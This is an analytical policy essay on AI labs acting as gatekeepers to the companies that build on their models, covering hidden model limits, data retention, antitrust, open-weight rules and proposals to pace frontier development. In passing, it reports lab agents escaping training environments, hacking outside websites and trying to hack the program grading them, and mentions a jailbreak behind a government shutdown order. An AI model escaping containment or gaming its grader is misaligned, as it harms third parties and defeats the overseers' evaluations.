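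The case is strong evidence that a lab can make its service worse for selected customers without their knowledge, which Ramzanali and Rajan had warned about in general terms. It is much weaker evidence that labs do this to application companies. The limits targeted people building frontier models, and outsiders learned of them because Anthropic disclosed them, though obscurely. But according to The Decoder, developers told The Information that they feared similar limits on basic features of AI-powered apps. If a lab secretly limited lease-reading in the same way, Halden would probably conclude that the new model was bad at reading leases.

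### Who keeps the customers' data

Anthropic also required every customer of Fable 5 to let it keep requests and answers for 30 days, even if the customer reached the model through another company's cloud. Businesses that handle sensitive information often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the lab doesn't store their requests after answering them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that the new rule overrode their existing agreements and that they could not opt out.

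Anthropic's reason for keeping the requests was that a skilled attacker can spread a crime over many requests and accounts, each of which looks harmless. A lab that discards the requests can't connect them. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, said it was difficult to use a model on these terms. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Under the new system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff.

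Competition probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its data retention requirement. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's relations with some old critics had also improved. Cognition, which owns Windsurf, was among the companies that praised the new system in Anthropic's announcement, though companies choose which customers they quote.

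Smaller companies have gained less so far. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page, still listed 30 days as the default retention period in November. While the new system was being introduced, eligible customers could have zero retention for their own internal work. A company that sells a product built on Claude could extend zero retention to its customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. A bank that used Claude to read its own leases might therefore get a privacy assurance that Halden could not offer a shopkeeper.

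### OpenAI's coding tool, purchases and rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic because it sells models to coding startups and also competes with them through Codex. Thompson cites an estimate that OpenAI's subscription buys Codex usage worth 70 times the price, an even larger discount than Anthropic's. OpenAI aimed the free months it offered in May at Anthropic's customers, but startups that paid OpenAI for every token also had to compete with the offer.

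Programmers had little reason to complain about the offer, and it made Anthropic's restrictions harder to maintain. But the offer may not last, as Axios expected every lab to move away from unlimited use eventually because agents can send thousands of requests where a person might send a few dozen. A startup that lost its customers to a free product would not automatically get them back when the price went up.

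OpenAI has also tried to grow by buying companies that build on models. If it had bought Windsurf, it would have owned a tool that lets programmers choose between its models and its rivals'. In September 2025 it hired the team behind Alex, an AI assistant for people who write iPhone apps, to work on Codex, and Alex soon stopped accepting new users. Owners agree to such deals and usually do well from them, but users may lose out because they have one fewer independent product to choose from.

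OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are relevant to the other fear, that labs will control access to customers. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on each completed sale. It said the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they used its checkout, along with factors such as price and availability. OpenAI said this was to give users a better experience. A shop that didn't want to pay the fee could still appear, but it might be ranked lower.

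In December 2025 OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers for review. Its rules then let apps sell physical goods but not digital subscriptions. Halden could have let existing customers use its lease reader inside ChatGPT, but not sold a shopkeeper the $50 subscription there. Apple allows such sales and takes a commission, so OpenAI's rule was stricter in one way, though Halden would have paid no fees.

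In March 2026, not long after introducing its own checkout, OpenAI let merchants go back to using theirs, saying that its first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants could easily do without OpenAI's checkout because most of their customers still came from elsewhere. Apple, by contrast, has mostly loosened its payment rules only under legal pressure. OpenAI has begun to write rules like a gatekeeper's, but sellers don't yet need ChatGPT enough for those rules to hurt them much.

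### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX already owned xAI, the maker of Grok, when it bought Cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI sold models first and then built tools that competed with their customers. SpaceX bought a tool that had depended on other labs' models, but the conflict of interest is much the same. SpaceX could make Grok the default in Cursor, or give it features that Claude and GPT don't get. It could also learn from Cursor's records which tasks programmers trust rival models to do.

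This would harm the other labs as well as Cursor's users, because Cursor is one of their routes to programmers. But many people chose Cursor because it offered several good models, and they could move to Claude Code or Codex if it pushed them towards a worse one. SpaceX would therefore risk a popular product to promote Grok, which far fewer businesses pay for than Claude or GPT.

The other labs must also decide whether to keep selling their models to Cursor. Kaplan's argument about Windsurf applies at least as well to Cursor, since Anthropic would now be selling Claude to a company that trains competing models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both refused, Cursor's users would lose most of their choice of models even if SpaceX did nothing to restrict it. A startup that wants to stay neutral between the labs therefore has to stay independent of them, and Cursor was among the few with enough revenue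 that it might have managed to.

### Shortages, copying and the freedom to choose customers

Labs can have ordinary reasons for treating customers badly, and the most convincing is a shortage of computing power. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge extra until it had more capacity. That would have affected all its subscribers, including those who used only Anthropic's own tools. A company inventing a shortage to hurt its competitors would be very unlikely to limit its own products too.

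The shortage explains why Anthropic had to limit some customers' use, but not why it chose those customers. It could have given every subscriber the same limit to use in any tool, which is roughly the policy it eventually adopted for outside apps. In the Windsurf case, Kaplan himself said the shortage was the lesser reason.

Labs may cause some harm through haste or carelessness. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse, Goldman reported. Anthropic had nothing to gain by making its own product worse, but a startup that saw its API get worse in the same month might easily have suspected that Anthropic was doing it deliberately.

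Fear of copying fits the Fable 5 case best. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the hidden limits as a response to rivals, especially in China, that might use Claude to build competing models. But Anthropic already had a separate, visible safeguard against distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why the company didn't also hide its limits on cyberattacks if hidden limits are harder to defeat. One possible answer is that a broad, visible filter on AI development would have annoyed many paying customers on the first day. The revised system card still calls the original version "competitive use safeguards", a name that suits a commercial rule at least as well as a safety measure. Fear of copying doesn't obviously explain Claude Design or OpenClaw's bills.

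The last defence is that companies can normally choose their customers. They don't have to supply a company that their biggest rival is about to buy, and American courts rarely force a firm to deal with a competitor. This is a good answer to Windsurf's complaint, because Google and others were willing to sell it models. It doesn't justify giving only five days' notice to a customer that has built its product around the supply and is willing to pay. It also doesn't justify hidden limits, since a customer that is openly refused can go elsewhere.

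### Changing the terms, and competing with customers

The third condition for a gatekeeper is that it can change its terms on its own. Anthropic did this repeatedly, with the Windsurf cutoff, the OpenClaw rules, the limits on Fable 5 and the retention rule, and customers found out afterwards. But it couldn't keep the new terms unchanged. The hidden limits on Fable 5 lasted about two days and the Windsurf cutoff about six weeks. Anthropic paused its new charges for outside tools ten weeks after it first blocked OpenClaw, and announced a replacement for the retention rule in less than three months.

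Anthropic's retreats didn't help everyone equally. It acted fastest for well-known researchers with large audiences, and it designed the new data system with big banks and companies such as Visa and Salesforce. A three-person startup, which has neither an audience nor a large contract, benefits when a lab changes a rule for all its customers, as Anthropic did with the hidden limits, but not when the lab negotiates exceptions.

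The fourth condition is that the gatekeeper competes with the companies that depend on it. The evidence for this is better than it was for Apple. Anthropic competes openly with Cursor and Figma, and OpenAI competes openly with the coding startups that buy its models. But selling a rival product is different from sabotaging a customer. The Windsurf case comes closest to foreclosure, because Anthropic turned away a willing buyer and gave competition as its main reason. Even then, Anthropic was more worried about OpenAI than about Windsurf.

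Most of the customers in these disputes could turn to another good supplier. Windsurf offered Gemini, and OpenClaw's users could try Codex. The researchers who protested about Fable 5 had fewer alternatives, since it led nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic tested it on. But they got the quickest response. Fear of losing sales doesn't easily explain that, because the limits affected so little traffic. Anthropic probably cared more about its reputation, which gives customers some protection, but only against conduct they can see.

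## When safety measures also limit competition

When Anthropic limited the help that Fable 5 would give to model builders, it cited both safety and its ban on building competing models, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. The same difficulty applies to four broader measures that labs or governments took or proposed in 2026: holding back the strongest models, limiting open-weight models, slowing frontier development, and exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law. Each has a serious safety argument behind it and could also protect the leading labs from competitors.

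### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos Preview, but said it was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its skill in cybersecurity. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. If software makers can use it a few months before criminals, they have a chance to repair the weaknesses first. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to everyone. Ben Thompson of Stratechery found it so capable that he could believe the earlier caution was justified.

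While a model is restricted, the lab decides who gets it. If Anthropic approved a large legal software company but not its competitor Halden, the approved company could sell a better lease reader than Halden until the restriction ended. The lab can also use the model in its own products and to speed up its research before any other company has it.

Many lab employees favour not releasing their labs' strongest internal models, according to the November Axios report that Parekh relayed. Employees often own shares in their companies, so they lose money if a model stays unsold. Their opinion is therefore better evidence of danger than a chief executive's warning, although they could also overestimate the power of what they have built.

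A model kept inside the company can still be dangerous, however. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, leading labs' AI agents have recently escaped the closed environments where the companies train them and hacked into outside websites. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but not from a lab that loses control of it. Withholding also gives the few people who can use the model an advantage over everyone else, and leaves fewer outsiders to look for its flaws.

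Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a partial answer: putting outside evaluators inside the labs. They would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and be free to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evaluators might notice a dangerous model, or an executive misusing one, without anyone having to release the model, but they would not give Halden access to it.

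### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the day after Fable 5 came out. The same month, the US government used its export powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

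In the statement Thompson quotes, Anthropic said the government's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique demonstrated and thought it revealed only a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. White House officials suggested that Anthropic's leaders were not taking national security seriously enough. Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington to argue that the order was a misunderstanding, and customers later regained access to Fable 5.

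The government has more immediate power over a lab than it has ever used against Apple's App Store. Apple is still in court over payment links that a judge ordered it to allow in 2021, whereas Anthropic switched off its best models as soon as it received a letter. But the government used that power to stop supply, which is much easier than making a company supply everyone on fair terms. If Halden had built its product on Fable 5, it would have lost access just as it would if Anthropic had closed its account, and switching to an older Claude model could have taken weeks.

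Thompson reports that Amazon apparently told the government about the jailbreak. As a large shareholder in Anthropic, Amazon had little reason to want Fable 5 off the market. But if one report of a jailbreak can take a model offline, a rival lab could benefit a great deal from looking for jailbreaks and reporting them, even if every report were true.

### Limits on open-weight models

The safety argument for limiting open-weight models is that nobody can take them back. A lab can fix a closed model or cut off a dangerous customer, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards and share the modified version. In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), even the companies that campaign for open models acknowledge "real and distinct risks" and say that modified versions are difficult to trace.

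Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, in which he opposed a possible ban on open models, according to Fortune (2026). The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, a16z and Y Combinator. They argue that open models let startups build products without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task, and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

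Halden would agree with most of this, because a good open model is its main protection if the labs raise prices or refuse to supply it. The letter's security argument is less convincing. Its signatories say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, but a lab could give defenders a closed model that is better than any open one, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. The argument works better for the many small companies that no lab would think of approving for access. Most of the signatories would also earn more if models were cheap, including Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models.

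Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, so OpenAI gave up little by signing. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, which Willison quotes. The company said it had never advocated a ban, but called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" and warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

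A ban would have helped Anthropic and OpenAI more than almost anyone, so Anthropic's statement that it doesn't want one counts somewhat in its favour. But stopping distillation would give them part of the same benefit, because distillation is one way cheaper models catch up. In its letter, Nvidia defends distillation as an ordinary technique and asks for narrow laws against unlawful copying. Both sides object to some copying, but they disagree about how much a developer may learn from a competitor's model, and each takes the position that suits its business.

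Amodei has also questioned how much open models spread power, writing in an exchange on X in August that they shift some of it to whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware makers. That is probably right for work that needs enormous computing power, such as automated research. It is much less true of Halden's work, since many cloud companies can run a model good enough to read a lease.

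### Slowing down the frontier

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development, by agreement or by law, so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

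The signatories also accept that no lab can realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so it was not an employee revolt. There is support outside the industry too. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

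In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development and gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks even one or two extra years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

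Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier lab would first bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. His forecast about the internet is speculative, but the attacks happened. He says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

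The effect on competition depends on which labs have to slow down. If the leading lab is six months ahead and a rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in a year. If the rule halves both labs' speed, the follower is still six months' work behind, but that work now takes it a year, so the leader's head start in time doubles even though the rule treats both labs equally.

Amodei has described pacing in ways that fit both versions. In August he wrote that Anthropic wanted to slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unconstrained, which he said would hurt the frontier labs and help their challengers. In the September essay he said coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These are compatible if he meant that no leading lab would fall behind another, but a leader that slows down while its followers don't will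 lose some of its advantage. Challengers should want the first version written into law before they support pacing.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators in the labs. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would restrain the leading lab more than most safety rules would, because the lab with the best model gains the most from using it to build the next one. Amodei still thinks a complete stop would be neither possible nor desirable.

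Altman agreed within a day that labs should pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. On 21 September OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for compatible national and international standards and common ways of measuring and reporting incidents. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, noted that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the effort at a time when Washington was already considering a hotline with China. OpenAI's proposal also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

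The proposal became more specific later. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from 1 December, describes a series of capability thresholds that a lab could cross only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Competitors have good reason to care about these details, because a lab that proposes the measurement probably knows how its own models will score.

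OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this weakened its competitive position somewhat. If so, the pause is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. The Associated Press gives a less flattering explanation for the labs' warnings, that both companies wanted to look like responsible leaders before selling shares. Both explanations could be true, because a company can fear its product and also know that caution appeals to investors.

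Hornstein reported that talk of pacing frontier development unnerved some startups. But Halden might be better off, because today's models can already read a lease. If the frontier moved more slowly, Halden would have fewer upgrades to adapt to, and cheap models would have more time to match the expensive ones.

### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

Agreements between labs to slow their releases face a legal problem, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Delaying new models together also protects the prices of old ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its lower prices would have saved Halden up to $3,000 a month, so a six-month delay agreed between the labs would have cost Halden up to $18,000.

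Fear of antitrust law may stop labs from cooperating on safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of an investigation could deter labs from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this clearly does good. In a later article for Lawfare, he quoted Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that antitrust fears are now a central reason labs don't cooperate on safety. But OpenAI told reporters in September that it had already talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, so the law hasn't prevented every such conversation.

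Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July to remove this fear, and two House members introduced a matching one. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to fight foreign distillation. But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers many other risks, including dangerous weapons, attacks on infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The bill exempts two kinds of cooperation, each with different safeguards.

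| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose must be almost entirely security | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must prove their purpose and good faith in court | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must notify the Justice Department first | No | Yes |
| Bill explicitly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and monopolisation | Yes | No |

The missing safeguard in the last row could matter to Halden. The second exemption covers agreements to limit the "release, deployment, use" of AI, as well as its development. Two labs could agree not to supply their best models to a certain kind of customer and call this a safety measure. They would still have to prove that security was almost their only purpose, which would be hard if those customers were lease-reading startups. A summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff lists boycotts and price-fixing among the practices that stay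 illegal, but omits that the text applies this limit only to information sharing. Congress could close the gap by applying the limit to both exemptions.

Companies would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction in their notice, but they would not need the Justice Department's approval. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so a company that lost access might never learn about the agreement behind it. If a plan qualified for the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it only by showing that it would probably increase the security risks, even if it also raised prices or reduced the number of competitors.

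Google supports the bill, as does an organisation through which health companies share information about cyberattacks, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026). Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver in September, saying that governments need only permit the labs' safety discussions, not take part in them. Constantin points out that Europe offers nothing similar. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only later guidance of this kind for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

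Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse and think safety talks could be structured differently. A milder objection is that labs don't need an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already recognise genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation, or whether agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance would probably be enough for labs to share the details of a cyberattack. It would offer less protection for an agreement to delay new models, because customers could still sue, and a lab's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on a judge's view of what counts as safety.

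### The accusation of regulatory capture

Joe Lonsdale's warning that safety rules could produce an oligopoly is the best-known version of the regulatory capture argument. His criticism is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and would probably profit from an oligopoly that included it. However, he also co-founded Palantir, which benefits if no lab dominates. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports that critics see Amodei's essay and OpenAI's September proposal as partly designed to protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Mills also cites Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which has an obvious interest in the outcome because it is a smaller developer that sells its own models to businesses.

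Safety measures usually limit competition by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose tests and paperwork cost any developer $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but it could put a company with sales of $10 million out of business. Miller argues in *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article for the Washington Examiner, that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers without such burdens, as Anthropic once was. However, SpaceX and Meta, the companies that have recently come closest to the leaders, could both easily pay for the tests.

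David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, objects for a different reason. According to Fortune (2026), he called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. He thinks models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. The delay would be serious, but it would affect the labs with the most advanced models first. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that those labs want the rules to protect themselves.

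In August, Amodei responded to the accusation of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic has asked the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. Amodei also argued that rules can spread power, writing that courts protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, even though they may look elitist.

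This is a good answer for a company like Halden, which trains no frontier models and sells far less than $500 million a year. It is weaker for a growing developer, because the rules would start to apply just as it became large enough to take customers from Anthropic. Even then, a $5 million cost would be only 1% of its sales. A slow approval process could do more harm, since a model that waits three months for a test may no longer be among the best when it is released.

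Exemptions also don't settle who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Someone in that position could sincerely want a slowdown and still be a poor choice to decide how fast everyone should go.

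### Sincere belief and good business

Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they take superintelligence more seriously than anyone else, so he disagrees with people who accuse the company of inventing dangers. He says this belief lets them justify one decision after another that also helps the business, and he calls the fit between Anthropic's safety policies and its commercial interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". Because a lab earns more when it owns the product that customers use directly, he expects Anthropic to restrict its API and offer more finished tools, and to give safety as the reason.

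Thompson compares Anthropic with Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. He respects this alignment between belief and business because it works. He also fears it in a company building something that could rival the power of a state, because people would find it harder to avoid such a company, convinced that it knows best, than to avoid buying a phone.

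The court record supports the comparison with Apple. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted Apple's security reasons for its closed system but found no such justification for the 30% rate. Apple's sincerity about screening apps for malware was therefore little evidence of why it controlled payments. Anthropic may likewise be sincere in its concern about biological weapons and still have commercial reasons for other restrictions, including some it calls safety measures.

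A bad rule can be harder to stop from inside a company when the people proposing it are sincere. Some employees would probably object if an executive proposed keeping customers' data to learn which products to copy. But if a safety team proposes keeping the same data to catch criminals, both the safety staff and the sales staff have an honest reason to approve. Thompson suspected that Anthropic would eventually train on the data it kept from Fable 5 if it didn't lose many customers over the policy. After customers complained and OpenAI made a rival offer, Anthropic instead offered customers a way to keep the data themselves. Thompson's fear may have been reasonable, but outside pressure seems to have been an effective check.

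His argument is also hard to refute. If a safety measure helps Anthropic, it fits the theory, and if a measure costs the company money, the theory's supporters can say that it builds the company's reputation. The best evidence against the theory would be a series of costly decisions that brought little publicity. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Withholding Mythos Preview for two months must have cost it some sales, although potential customers also learned from the announcement how powerful the model was.

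### Whether a useful rule can also be a justified one

Companies that make smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, and the alarms still save lives. If a safety measure benefits whoever proposes it, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Likewise, Meta and Nvidia gain from looser rules on open models, but that doesn't prove the models are dangerous.

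A better test is whether another version of the measure would protect people equally well while helping its proponent less. The courts asked a similar question about Apple's closed system, and Epic lost partly because it could not prove that a less restrictive one would work as well. Two of Anthropic's own rules originally gave it more control than it needed, as it in effect conceded when it made Fable 5's hidden limits visible and let customers keep their own data.

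The test gives different results for the four broader measures. A ban on open-weight models looks hardest to justify, because the government could test the few that come close to the frontier and leave the rest alone. Amodei says he supports a similar approach, which the Trump administration was reportedly taking. Pacing passes the test more easily if it slows only the leading models. The antitrust exemption would pass more easily if both of its parts ruled out boycotts.

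Restricted release is the hardest case. A lab that withholds a dangerous model will inevitably have access to it before anyone else. But it could let an outside body choose which companies get early access, or keep the model from its own product teams until customers can use it too. Jeremy Howard goes further, suggesting that a leading lab should stop using its best model for frontier research. This would remove most of the lab's competitive advantage, but also its best tool for safety research.

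### Where the two camps meet

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, signed it. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

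The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. A safety researcher can read this as a complaint that Anthropic is risking everyone's lives, while an accelerationist can read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants to restrict other companies from doing what it does itself. Both object to a private company deciding how much danger is acceptable and which companies may create it.

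The two camps could probably agree on some measures, such as outside evaluators who can publish what they see in a lab. A safety researcher would want the evaluators to look for dangerous models, and a founder like Halden's would want to know whether a lab was withholding a model for safety or competitive reasons. But if the evaluators found that an unreleased model was dangerous, the safety researcher would want the lab to stop using it, while many accelerationists would want the lab to share it.

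## Proposed rules for AI labs, and what remedies against Apple and Google achieved

Outside evaluators could tell a founder why a lab was withholding a model, but they could not make the lab sell it. Halden would need a law to force a sale. The main proposal would require labs to treat the companies that depend on them no worse than their own products.

Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler argued for this duty in May 2026. Wheeler used to run the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which under him adopted net neutrality rules to stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. He and Ramzanali point out that railroads and telephone companies also had to serve customers without discrimination. They want to bar labs from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy those customers'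 products.

### What the duty would forbid

Ramzanali and Rajan had already drafted a law in January. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers in similar situations, and it counts the lab's own applications as customers, along with those of its investors, partners and any company it has invested in. Halden might need the rule to cover those companies, because OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models. That gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than Halden, and Ramzanali and Rajan say current law doesn't prevent this.

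Suppose Halden's lab launches its own lease reader.

| What the lab does | Under the draft law |
|---|---|
| Sells and advertises its lease reader | Allowed |
| Offers every customer faster service at a higher price | Allowed |
| Closes an account that someone is using for fraud | Allowed |
| Closes Halden's account because Halden is now a competitor | Forbidden |
| Gives its lease reader the newest model a month before Halden, without a good reason | Forbidden |
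| Slows Halden's service first when computing power is short | Forbidden |
| Uses Halden's private business information to improve its lease reader | Forbidden |
| Charges Halden a fee for also using another lab's model | Forbidden |
| Sells its lease reader for less than Halden pays for the model | Unclear |

The unclear case may be the most important. Halden pays the lab $15 a month for each shopkeeper, so it could not match the price if the lab sold its own lease reader for $14. Halden could call this an unreasonable advantage, which the draft also bans. The lab could reply that it charges everyone the same API price and has chosen to lose money on its lease reader. Cursor had much the same problem with Claude Code, so the law should settle whether this is allowed.

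Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That seems likely but not certain, because Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from an independent one. They also describe a January 2026 dispute in which Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's argument would be stronger there, because xAI, unlike Windsurf, trained frontier models itself.

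The draft would also make labs publish their prices and their policies on quality and refusing service somewhere easy to find on their websites. Anthropic's obscure disclosure of the hidden limits on Fable 5 would probably not have met this requirement.

### Detecting worse service

In a version of *The Inference Bottleneck* written with Marcelo Celani, Besanson expects labs that want to hold back competitors to do it mainly by worsening service rather than raising prices. Halden would notice a higher price on its next bill, but it couldn't tell from the bill that its requests had waited longer in a queue. If a customer complains, the lab can cite a shortage of computing power or safety concerns. Besanson cites research suggesting that a platform may do best by keeping its rivals "living but not thriving", since it still benefits from having them around.

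A difference in speed doesn't prove discrimination, because the lab's own application may run in the same data centre as the model. An auditor would therefore compare only requests from the same region and at the same level of service, and look for a speed gap that persists.

Besanson suggests flagging gaps of more than 15% over a rolling seven-day period, unless the lab has documented an objective reason. The audit would cover refused requests and the slowest responses. Suppose 95% of the lease reader's requests finish within ten seconds, and 95% of Halden's finish within twelve. The gap is 20%, so the lab would have to explain it. The auditor would not need to see anyone's private data or the model's weights.

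Speed tests would not help if an AI agent never sent shopkeepers to Halden. Besanson wants labs to record which services an agent could have chosen, which one it chose, and whether a business deal influenced the choice. Besanson also proposes a duty to offer similar buyers fair terms, a fast way to settle disputes, temporary orders when an audit finds discrimination, and fines based on the lab's revenue from running models.

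These proposals are practical, but a lab could get around the audit. It could slow Halden by 14% indefinitely, or recognise the auditor's requests and serve them faster, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Auditors could reduce the second problem by measuring real customers' traffic. More seriously, the audit doesn't measure how good the answers are, so it would probably have missed the hidden limits on Fable 5. To catch such limits, testers would have to send the same leases through Halden's connection and the lab's own product, then mark the answers.

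### Objections to a neutrality duty

One objection is the cost of compliance. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has no size threshold, so it would apply to a small developer with ten customers as well as to OpenAI. Besanson would apply the duties only to a lab that many products depend on, whose model stays better than the alternatives, and that competes with its customers. Europe's Digital Markets Act also has thresholds, and according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it covers seven companies and imposes no compliance costs on others. A similar threshold would answer most of this objection.

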